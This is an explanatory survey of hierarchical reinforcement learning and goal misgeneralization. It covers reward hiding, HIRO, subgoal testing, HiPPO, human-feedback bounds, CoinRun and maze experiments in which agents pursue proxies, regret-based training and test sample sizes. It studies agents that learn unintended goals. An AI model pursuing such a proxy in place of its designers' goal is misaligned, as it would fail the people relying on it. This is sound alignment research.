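In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton deliberately separated the lower level's reward from the higher level's purpose. In their hierarchy, each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers below it and rewards them. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for completing its task whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that fails its task earns nothing, even if it accidentally brought about what the manager needed. Under information hiding, each level has only the information it needs for its own decisions, so a sub-manager does not know its manager's task, and the levels above do not know how the sub-manager does its own.

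Both principles make learning easier. The crate controller can learn to reach bay 5 even in an episode where the planner should have chosen bay 2, because the planner's mistake does not affect the controller's reward. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* discusses option-critic, an architecture that removes this separation by training its sub-policies on the environment's reward alone. Such systems often end up with one sub-policy that runs for the whole episode, or with sub-policies that stop after every step, so the hierarchy no longer divides the work.

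The controller has neither the incentive nor the information to protect the plan's purpose. If its input doesn't indicate that the crate holds glassware, it can't infer that the crate must stay level, and under reward hiding, breakages don't reduce its reward.

### Rewards that depend only on position

HIRO's higher level outputs a desired change in the state, $g_t$, and the lower level earns

$$r(s_t,g_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = -\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert_2,$$

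which is the negative distance between the target state and the state it reaches. If a robot at position 2 receives the subgoal +3, the target is 5. A step to 2.5 leaves a distance of 2.5, so the reward is −2.5. HIRO then changes the subgoal to +2.5, which keeps the target at 5 until the higher level chooses again.

In the experiments in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the lower-level reward for a simulated ant depends only on the positions of its torso and joints, not on its velocity or on any object in the environment. In the Ant Push task, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into its own path, so it has to go round to the left and push the block to the right. Two ants in the same pose, with the same target, earn the same lower-level reward even if one has cleared the block and the other has jammed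 it.

HIRO reached the target in 92% of Ant Push trials. Its higher level earns reward for approaching the target, so it can learn a sequence of positions that moves the block as a side effect. Following those positions pushes the block aside only if the block starts in its usual place. If it started elsewhere, the lower level could follow the same positions and earn the same reward without touching the block.

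*MGHRL* uses a similar measure for a simulated robot arm. A subgoal counts as reached once the gripper is close enough to the target position, so the lower level's reward is the same whether the gripper is holding the box, has dropped it or has never touched it. The designers reasonably chose this measure because a controller trained only to move the gripper can serve many tasks.

The system succeeded in 100% of tests when it only had to move the gripper to a position, 92% when it had to pick up a box and place it, 76% when it had to push the box, and 36% when it had to hit a puck so that it slid to a target. This decline may partly reflect the gripper's position becoming a worse measure of success, but the tasks also differ in difficulty for other reasons, since PEARL, a non-hierarchical method, succeeded in 98% of pick-and-place tests and only 5% of sliding tests. The system's 92% success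 rate on pick-and-place also shows that a system can learn to move a box even when the controller's reward doesn't depend on the box.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) distinguishes two senses in which a hierarchical policy can be optimal. A policy is recursively optimal if each part is the best possible for its own subtask, given the parts below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more overall. For two levels, with $V$ for the overall return and $V_{LL}$ for the return on the controller's own reward, the recursive version optimizes in two stages:

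$$\pi_{LL}^{rec}\in\arg\max_{\pi_{LL}}V_{LL}(\pi_{LL}),\qquad \pi_{HL}^{rec}\in\arg\max_{\pi_{HL}}V(\pi_{HL},\pi_{LL}^{rec}).$$

The hierarchical version chooses both policies together to maximize $V(\pi_{HL},\pi_{LL})$.

Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors, and the only available subgoal is "leave the room". Every step costs one point.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total steps | Controller's return for leaving | Return if the cost after the door also counts |
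|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 | −3 | −13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −9 |

The controller takes the near door because a reward of −3 is better than −5. That policy is recursively optimal, but it takes 13 steps even though the hierarchy allows a policy that takes 9. More training cannot help, because the controller already performs its subtask perfectly and the higher level has no other subgoal to send.

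Dietterich's method lets designers add a reward that depends on the state in which a subtask ends. If they add −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one, the controller chooses the far door. But to set those numbers, designers must know how valuable each exit is, which the higher level was supposed to work out. Fixed numbers can also become outdated. If the goal moves to the other side of the building, the controller still takes the far door, which is now only a proxy for the shorter route.

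The alternative is to specify the door in the subgoal. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton) describes a maze of rooms in which the higher level chooses the north, south, east or west door. The lower-level controller then only has to find the quickest way to that door.

Whether the original example is a mismatch between levels depends on what the higher level represents. If it represents only "out of the room", the controller has achieved that, and the instruction was too vague. If it represents the route through the far door but can send only "leave the room", the levels are mismatched, partly because the subgoal code can't express the route.

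### How the higher level can compensate

The higher level learns from the overall reward it obtains through its controller. Suppose the ant's controller always stops one unit to the left of its target. The higher level can learn to aim one unit to the right, so the ant ends up where the task requires. Overall reward is then high, and the fault appears only when someone compares the subgoals with where the ant stops.

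HIRO's training procedure makes this kind of compensation easy to learn. Both levels train at once, so the controller's response to a subgoal changes over time and old records become misleading. HIRO therefore relabels each old record with a subgoal that would make the current controller likely to repeat the recorded actions. It scores a candidate subgoal $\tilde g$ by

$$-\tfrac12\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu^{lo}(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert_2^2,$$

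where $a_i$ is a recorded action and $\mu^{lo}(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action that the current controller would choose. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random subgoals near that change.

If the controller stops short, a record of the ant moving four units to the right would tend to receive a label near "move five", because that subgoal now produces those actions. HIRO introduced relabelling to stabilize training. The claim that relabelling could also hide a faulty controller is an inference from how it works. The experiments measured returns and success rates, which would both stay high if the higher level compensated for the fault.

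Compensation can cause failures when the controller or the environment changes. If engineers replace the controller with an accurate one, the ant will stop one unit too far to the right. If the old controller missed its targets because it followed the left-hand wall, the correction will fail in a corridor where that wall is further away. A monitor that takes subgoals literally will also raise alarms on successful runs.

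Freezing the controller would not rule this out, because the higher level can compensate for a fixed fault too. In HIRO's experiments, training the controller first and then freezing it helped considerably in the simplest task, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs, but reduced performance in the harder navigation tasks. The HIRO paper attributes the loss to those tasks needing different low-level behaviour at different stages.

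### Teaching the higher level about the controller

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) takes a different approach to records from a changing controller. If the higher level asks for position 5 and the robot ends at 4, the paper's system, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, stores the event as though the higher level had asked for 4. The higher level therefore learns as if its controller were perfect, and it does not learn from these records that asking for 5 is a way to reach 4.

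The stored subgoals also give the higher level no evidence about which subgoals are out of reach, because the lower level reached each of them within its limit of $H$ actions. The estimated values of more distant subgoals are therefore unconstrained and can be far too high. Levy and colleagues correct this with subgoal testing. In a fraction of cases (30% in their simulated-robot experiments), the lower level has to pursue the subgoal without the random variation that normally helps it explore. If it misses, the higher level receives a reward of $-H$. With $H=5$, a missed test gives a reward of $-5$, while an ordinary higher-level step that does not reach the final goal gives $-1$.

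They compared three-level agents with and without these tests. Agents without the tests performed significantly worse. Their higher levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in $H$ actions, and the estimated values of those subgoals were high. Performance was also significantly worse when the system penalized every missed subgoal, including misses caused by exploration, probably because the higher levels then chose subgoals that were too close.

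In the crate robot, subgoal testing corrects the wrong level. Suppose the planner sets bay 5 as the subgoal and the controller goes to bay 3. The test penalizes the planner for choosing bay 5. If the controller does not improve, the planner may learn to choose bay 3 instead. The subgoal then matches where the controller goes, but the customer still doesn't get the crate. If the test checks only the gripper's position, it also passes a controller that reaches bay 5 but lifts the wrong crate.

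Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also adjust the higher level. When a subgoal leads to low reward, the higher level cannot tell whether the subgoal was a bad choice or the controller failed to reach it. They add the controller's expected return $\eta_w$ to the higher level's own $\eta_m$:

$$\eta'_m=\eta_m+\lambda\eta_w.$$

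The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the controller's return counts in the higher level's objective. Suppose one subgoal yields an overall return of 4 and a controller return of −200, while another yields 3.5 and −100. With $\lambda=0$, the higher level chooses the first. With $\lambda=0.01$, the totals are 2 and 2.5, so it chooses the second, which the controller can follow more closely.

In the apple-gathering task, where each apple is worth +1 and each bomb −1, this raised the maximum return from 3.04 ± 0.54 under standard hierarchical training to 4.10 ± 0.18, averaged over ten training runs. Larger values of $\lambda$ slowed or stopped training. Small values improved the controller's return but did not noticeably change the overall return, so following subgoals more closely did not by itself improve task performance.

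The added term doesn't change the controller's reward. If that reward ignores the crate, the planner gains an extra incentive to choose subgoals that earn a high controller reward, regardless of what happens to the crate. The method makes the levels easier to coordinate, but it can lead both to optimize for the proxy.

### Retraining the controller on the task

*Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) introduces HiPPO, a method in which the higher level selects one of several skills to run for a number of steps. Both the higher level and the skills learn from the task's own reward, so HiPPO does not use reward hiding.

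In one of the paper's experiments, the lower level's reward clearly missed the higher level's purpose. The experiment started with six skills for simulated snake and ant robots, learned from a reward for moving as far as possible. The paper calls this a "proxy reward", meaning a substitute used before the real task is available. The new task was to gather apples and avoid bombs, with a penalty for moving fast. A higher level that could only choose among the existing skills had no cautious one to select.

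Li and colleagues compared training both levels together with freezing the skills and training only the higher level. The two approaches improved at the same rate at first, but training both levels together led to higher final performance. They presented the results as learning curves, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

Of these methods, only HiPPO can remove an unwanted preference from the lower level, and only if the preference lowers reward during the new training. Fast movement lowered reward because of the penalty, but a habit of going to bay 3 would have no effect on reward if the blue crate were still always there.

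HiPPO also fits the two-level picture less closely than HIRO. Its higher level sends a skill number, which doesn't describe a state of the world. "Skill 4" means whatever skill 4 currently does, and that can change during training. A person could compare the robot's behaviour with the task, but not with what the higher level chose, because the skill number has no meaning apart from the behaviour it produces.

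### Human feedback at both levels

The overall reward may have to come from people, who can't reliably judge very long outputs. In Yan and Lipton's 2024 theoretical study of this problem, an episode consists of $H_h$ high-level choices, each followed by $H_l$ low-level actions, and a person can assess a sequence no longer than the larger of those two numbers. In their example, the higher level chooses the arguments of an essay and the lower level writes them out. An essay with 20 arguments of 200 words each has 4,000 words, but the person never has to rate more than 200 words at once.

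They assume that a known function $g(s,a)$ gives the exact state that should result from high-level choice $a$ in state $s$, and that some low-level policy can always reach it. When people give numerical scores, the low-level reward at step $h$ of a subtask is

$$r_{l,h}(s',a')=r(s',a')+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{h=H_l\text{ and }s'=g(s,a)\}.$$

The first term is the person's score for the step, between 0 and 1. The second is a bonus for ending in the required state. The bonus has to be large, at least $2H_hH_l$, because otherwise a low-level policy could collect good scores but finish in a state from which the rest of the task goes badly. In the essay example, the bonus would be at least 8,000, while the scores within one argument add up to at most 200.

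Regret is the total return lost during learning, compared with the best policy. For $K$ episodes, Yan and Lipton prove that

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big)\le\tilde O(\sqrt K)$$

with high probability, when a standard algorithm handles each subtask. Here $V^*$ is the return of the best policy for the given $g$, $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. Average regret per episode therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$, so a hundred times as many episodes reduces it about tenfold. Losses from the subtasks add up and do not multiply. People need only score the low-level steps, because the sum of those scores tells the higher level how much each choice was worth.

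Comparisons carry less information than scores. A person might prefer one draft of an essay's opening argument to another, and one draft of its closing argument to another, but these preferences don't show whether the essay gains more from a good opening or a good closing. Yan and Lipton prove that every deterministic method of learning the higher level from low-level comparisons alone has some problem on which its regret does not shrink, however many comparisons it receives. In general, people must therefore compare sequences of high-level choices too, unless all subtasks share one linear reward function and the low-level comparisons already cover the differences that matter between high-level plans.

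A person comparing two plans must imagine how the lower level would carry them out. If they judge the plans by the lower level's current performance, the error falls as $N_l^{-1/2}+N_h^{-1/2}$, where $N_l$ and $N_h$ are the numbers of low-level and high-level comparisons. If they imagine perfect execution, which is easier, the first term becomes $N_l^{-1/4}$. Halving that part of the error then takes sixteen times as many low-level comparisons, rather than four times as many.

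This difference matters for level mismatch. A person who imagines perfect execution will approve of "fetch the blue crate" whatever the controller does. A person who judges current performance can take the controller's habits into account, but only if the available trials reveal them. Yan and Lipton assume that the labeler knows how well the lower level performs, but leave open how the labeler would learn this.

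Their low-level reward gives the bonus only for the exact required state, so it avoids the gap in a gripper-only measure. They acknowledge that this protection depends on how good the function $g$ is. In the two-door example, if $g$ offers only the near door, a 13-step policy has zero regret. The theorem also concerns learning in a fixed environment, so it gives no guarantee if someone has moved the crate.

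### Proxies in experiments on unreachable subgoals

The experiments on HIRO, subgoal testing, cooperation and HiPPO aimed mainly for faster and more stable learning. They provide evidence about which level a method changes, but they do not show how often controllers follow proxies, because a proxy that works throughout training does not affect training returns.

The value of testing a policy in an altered environment depends on what is altered. Li and colleagues changed the robots' mass, friction and other physical properties without training the policies further. When they changed the snake's mass, the return of HiPPO with a fixed skill length fell from 4.38 to 3.28. This shows that the policy was sensitive to the change in its body, but not that its goal had changed, because the task was still to collect apples and avoid bombs.

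A missed subgoal is also ambiguous. Subgoal testing gives the same penalty to a robot that stalls on the way to bay 5 and to one that drives smoothly to bay 3. To tell the possible faults apart, an experimenter would have to score the subgoal's measure and the plan's purpose separately in each trial:

| | Plan's purpose achieved | Plan's purpose not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgoal's measure satisfied** | Normal operation | The measure omits something the plan needs |
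| **Subgoal's measure not satisfied** | Compensation by the higher level, or luck | Lack of skill, or pursuit of a proxy |

Two explanations still fit the lower right cell, so the experimenter would also need to record where the robot went. Kreidieh and colleagues come closest to this design because they report both the controller's return and the overall return, but they average each over training, so their results cannot show whether the two diverged in the same trial.

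## Why training can favour a proxy over the intended feature

A controller can learn a proxy even when the subgoal code is complete and the reward is correct. Suppose the warehouse planner sends "fetch the blue crate" in full, and the controller is rewarded only for bringing that crate. If the crate is nearly always in bay 3 during training, driving to bay 3 earns almost as much reward as looking for the crate. Training therefore only weakly favours the intended feature, and other influences, such as which cue is easier to learn, can determine which feature the controller learns.

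### The size of the training signal

Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of training episodes that are separated trials, and let $c$ be the average reward that a controller loses by following the proxy in one of them. In all the other episodes the two strategies earn the same. The difference in expected reward per episode is therefore

$$J_{feature}-J_{proxy}=(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0+\varepsilon\cdot c=\varepsilon c.$$

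If $\varepsilon=0$, the difference is zero however large $c$ is. Fetching the wrong crate might be disastrous in use, but no training episode reflects that harm. If $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $c=10$, the difference is 0.2. If a successful episode earns 10, a controller that always follows the proxy averages 9.8, or 98% of the maximum.

Random variation in returns can easily hide a gap of that size. If each episode's return has a standard deviation of 3, then after 100 episodes with each strategy, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.42, more than twice the gap.

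The signal also weakens as the proxy takes hold. Let $p$ be the probability that the controller follows the proxy in a separated trial, so that its expected return is $J_{feature}-\varepsilon c\,p$. If a single adjustable number $u$ sets this probability through the logistic function $p=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the slope that training follows is

$$\frac{dJ}{du}=-\varepsilon c\,p(1-p).$$

With $\varepsilon c=0.2$, the slope is −0.05 when $p=0.5$ but only about −0.002 when $p=0.99$. A controller that nearly always drives to bay 3 rarely collects the reward that would correct it. Real networks have millions of parameters, but the sketch shows why the cue a controller learns first can have a lasting advantage.

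Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result for training that ends with a policy whose expected return is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best, where returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training layouts that are $C$-distinguishing, with the rest non-distinguishing. If $\alpha\le\delta$, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy everywhere.

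The proof constructs that policy by choosing, in every layout, a behaviour that is best for the proxy. By definition, this causes no loss in the non-distinguishing layouts. In the others the loss is at most 1, so the total loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. If a share $\beta$ of the layouts in deployment are $C$-distinguishing, the same policy can lose more than $\beta C$ in deployment. For example, with $\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.8$, it loses at most 0.02 in training but can lose more than 0.8 in deployment.

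The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy. Which policy results depends on the learner and the task.

### Experiments with coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues expect that when an agent learns a proxy, the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may use simpler features, or features that the network and training algorithm favour. It may also offer more frequent reward. The environment must still be varied enough to teach general skills, because otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails when something changes.

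Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates many layouts. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 layouts, the researchers moved the coin to random accessible places. The agent still crossed the layouts competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

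The terrain varied across the 100,000 training layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training layouts, agents pursued it far more reliably in tests, and higher percentages made them more reliable still.

However, placing the coin at random doesn't always produce a separated trial, because an agent running right may pick it up on the way. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports training a similar agent and testing it on 50,000 layouts with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moved right, with random jumps. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding hazards. They also show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

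These figures give a rough estimate of the signal in the 2% experiment. If a rightward run collects 59% of moved coins, the average loss $c$ is at most about 4.1, so $\varepsilon c$ is at most about 0.08 per episode. This signal was enough to change what the agent learned, probably because training was so long. With a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes, of which about 4,000 would have had a randomly placed coin.

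In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy unless their training region was quite large.

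The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was now an unreliable guide to the cheese. A small $c$ may partly explain it. If the cheese is near the corner, heading for the corner first may add only a short detour. They discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of a reward of 10 by about 0.2. Losing 0.2 in every episode reduces the average reward as much as losing 10 in 2% of episodes. They did not report the length of the detours, so this is a conjecture.

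In another of their games, the agent must collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collection was easier to learn because agents pick up keys more often than they open chests. The experiment did not vary how often either event occurred, so it doesn't establish that this was the cause.

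The last maze experiment removed position as a cue. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of trials (n = 102), excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Colour and shape had always agreed in training, so $\varepsilon$ was zero and the reward could not have favoured either. The preference for colour must have come from the network, the training algorithm or the way the game draws its objects. The training reward fits "yellow things" and "lines" equally well, so whether the preference counts as a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

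All these agents have a single policy and receive no subgoals, so the experiments show how an acting system learns a proxy but do not show a mismatch between levels. A controller faces the same problem if following its subgoal has always required the same actions as following a simpler cue.

### How earlier training shapes the choice

Designers could anticipate proxies better if they could predict which features a learner will favour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this with 298 agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most agents to reach a different object, and some training mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. Finally, they tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects, with 100 episodes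 per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

Shape generally had a stronger influence than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so this bias can't explain both results. The preference also depended on the particular object. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

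Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed little preference for the new one.

Brown and Young's model of this process assigns each object a value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The vector $\phi$ lists the object's features, $w$ holds ten numbers that change during training, and the fixed matrix $S$ describes how strongly each feature attracts learning and how training on one feature affects another. Training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ raises that goal's value towards a target $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant fitted to the data. If training continues until the value reaches the target, the new weights are

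$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^T\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi_g.$$

The update depends on the shortfall, $1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw$. If an old feature already gives the goal some value, less value is left for a new feature to add. The table shows this for a simplified case in which all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the target is 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
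|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the first stage, red alone gives the red cross a value of 0.5. The second stage supplies the missing 0.5 and divides it between red and cross. The agent then values diamonds more than crosses, even though it was trained on crosses most recently.

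Using the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version that considered only the last training goal reached 77.28%. In a stricter comparison that excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.03% and 71.69%. These scores come from the data used to fit the models, but the full model's average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when the researchers tested it on held-out agents.

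The order of training mattered less than its content. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 87.10%, only slightly below the full model. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one kind of network, so some individual preferences may be due to chance in a single run.

If the pattern holds for controllers, fine-tuning could leave an early proxy in place. A controller that first learned to go to bay 3 would already do well in later training if the blue crate was usually in that bay, so it would gain little extra reward by learning to use the crate's colour.

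### Training where the proxy fails

The direct remedy is to train on more trials that separate the proxy from the intended feature. The share needed varies between environments. In CoinRun, 2% helped a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds similar to Langosco and colleagues' games and varied the share of layouts that separate the two features from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, which draws layouts from a fixed distribution, agents in two of the games followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

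Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training layouts by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax-regret training seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In practice, a second process, the adversary, repeatedly selects layouts where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the crate controller always drives to bay 3, it has high regret on layouts with the crate in bay 5, so the adversary presents those layouts more often. This increases $\varepsilon$ for as long as the proxy persists.

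Their second theorem guarantees that this works under ideal conditions. Suppose a policy's worst-case regret is within $\delta$ of the smallest possible. The smallest possible is zero, because a policy that sees the whole layout could in principle act optimally in every layout. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most $\delta$. Its regret in deployment can't exceed this, however common separated trials are there, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution.

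Maximizing regret avoids layouts where no policy could do better than the current one, because the regret there is zero. An adversary that minimized return instead could keep presenting a crate behind a locked door, and the controller would learn nothing from it.

The researchers tested two practical regret-based methods. PLR stores high-regret layouts and replays them, and ACCEL also edits stored layouts to create similar ones. In the game where the cheese usually sat in a corner, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1% of layouts were distinguishing, while standard training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing layouts they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

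Computing exact regret required an algorithm that solved each maze, and most real tasks have no such algorithm. The practical alternative estimates regret by treating the best return so far in a layout as the maximum. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. The estimate can fail badly when success is rare. If the crate controller has never fetched anything from bay 5, the best return there is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero and the adversary gains nothing by selecting that layout.

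The adversary also needs access to layouts that separate the proxy from the feature. When the original distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable in those layouts. A controller rewarded only for its gripper's position has zero regret when it reaches the dock without the crate.

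Armstrong and colleagues studied how an agent can adapt when new layouts provide no reward. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun layouts with moved coins and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at example images. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test layouts, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without human help reached 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the method, and lead author Stuart Armstrong worked for Aligned AI. The improvement doesn't justify the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, although some may have been very hard to reach.

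### How many separated trials a test needs

An ordinary evaluation resembles training, so it can also fail to distinguish a controller that follows the proxy from one that follows the intended feature. The two can behave identically until a trial separates the proxy from the feature. In the two cheese games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents earned high returns on ordinary layouts regardless of how they were trained, even the agents that went to the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere.

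If the proxy and the intended feature differ in 2% of trials, a test of 100 randomly drawn trials has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of including none of them. A controller that always follows the proxy would then pass.

The tester can instead run only separated trials. If the controller follows the proxy in a fraction $p$ of them, the chance of seeing no such behaviour in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

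$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Separated trials, none with proxy-following | Upper bound on the rate | Ordinary trials needed on average to obtain them, if 2% are separated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 |

A single instance of proxy-following in 100 trials would raise the bound from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

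A trial is useful only if the two strategies would lead to different outcomes. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, an agent that seemed to ignore the coin still collected it in 59% of layouts, so at most 41% could have exposed the proxy. Running 300 such layouts would therefore give at most about 123 useful trials. Success in all of them would put an upper bound of about 2.4% on the failure rate, compared with 1% if all 300 were useful.

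The trials also need to be independent. A tester learns little about other layouts by running the same one 100 times, especially if the controller always takes the same action in the same situation. The bound applies only to the range of situations from which the tester drew the trials. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese at 122 different positions and found that some agents succeeded at most positions but failed at others. A test that left out those other positions would have missed the failures.

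More trials of the same kind cannot reveal a proxy that the tester has not separated from the intended feature. Moving the blue crate to other bays, as robotics researchers do with objects, tests whether the controller relies on the crate's usual place. But if the blue crate is also the only one with a handle, a controller that looks for handles would pass 300 of these trials and still fetch the wrong crate when a red one with a handle arrives. A regret-maximizing adversary can find failures without anyone identifying the proxy first, but only if the simulator can put handles on red crates.

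## Actors, critics and internal plans in game-playing agents

Parts of an agent can learn different things even when the agent has no separate controller, as the inconsistency between the actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent shows.

### How the actor and the critic train together

The agent learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the actor and the critic on the same experience. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two objectives. The critic adjusts its estimate $\hat V(o_t)$ for each observation $o_t$ in a batch $B$ to bring it closer to a target $\hat V_t$, which depends on the rewards that followed:

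$$\ell_V=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o_t\in B}\big(\hat V(o_t)-\hat V_t\big)^2.$$

The actor makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. The measure of "better" is the advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat A_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(o_{t+1})-\hat V(o_t).$$

Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 before a jump and 8 after it, and the jump itself earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.999, the advantage is about +2, so training makes that jump more likely. PPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. Apart from a small bonus for varied actions, the actor maximizes

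$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 in that round does not increase the objective any further.

After training, an observer can still compute the critic's estimate at each step, but only the actor affects what the agent does.

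### What the CoinRun critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average value estimate over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun layouts, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a layout than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. If the critic had predicted reward from the coin, it would have given a lower value to the end of a layout without one.

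They also made attribution maps, which show how strongly a slight change in each pixel would affect the critic's output. The wall at the end of the layout stood out at least as much as the coin. But the direction of the effect was often hard to interpret, and buzzsaws, which are hazards, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore relied only on the size of the effect, and they concede that the maps alone do not show whether the coin matters somewhat. The comparison of images is better evidence because it measures the effect of removing the whole coin.

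### The permeable wall

In training, moving right and going to the end wall led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. If the actor had generalized consistently with the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Instead, it passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right.

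If the 114 cases were independent, they put an upper bound of about 2.6% on how often this agent would stop at such a wall. They also resolve an ambiguity in the original CoinRun test, where an agent that ran to the end could have been seeking the wall or simply moving right.

Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin. The critic learned to predict reward at the wall, which is accurate only while the coin is beside the wall. The actor, trained partly on the critic's estimates, learned to move right, which ends at the wall only while the wall is solid.

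The experiment doesn't establish that the actor inherited its error from the critic, although the phrase implies that it did. The advantage also includes the reward, so the actor could have learned to move right directly from collecting coins. Training the actor with a critic that values the coin correctly would test this. Langosco and colleagues suggest that differences between the actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even then, but they did not run that experiment.

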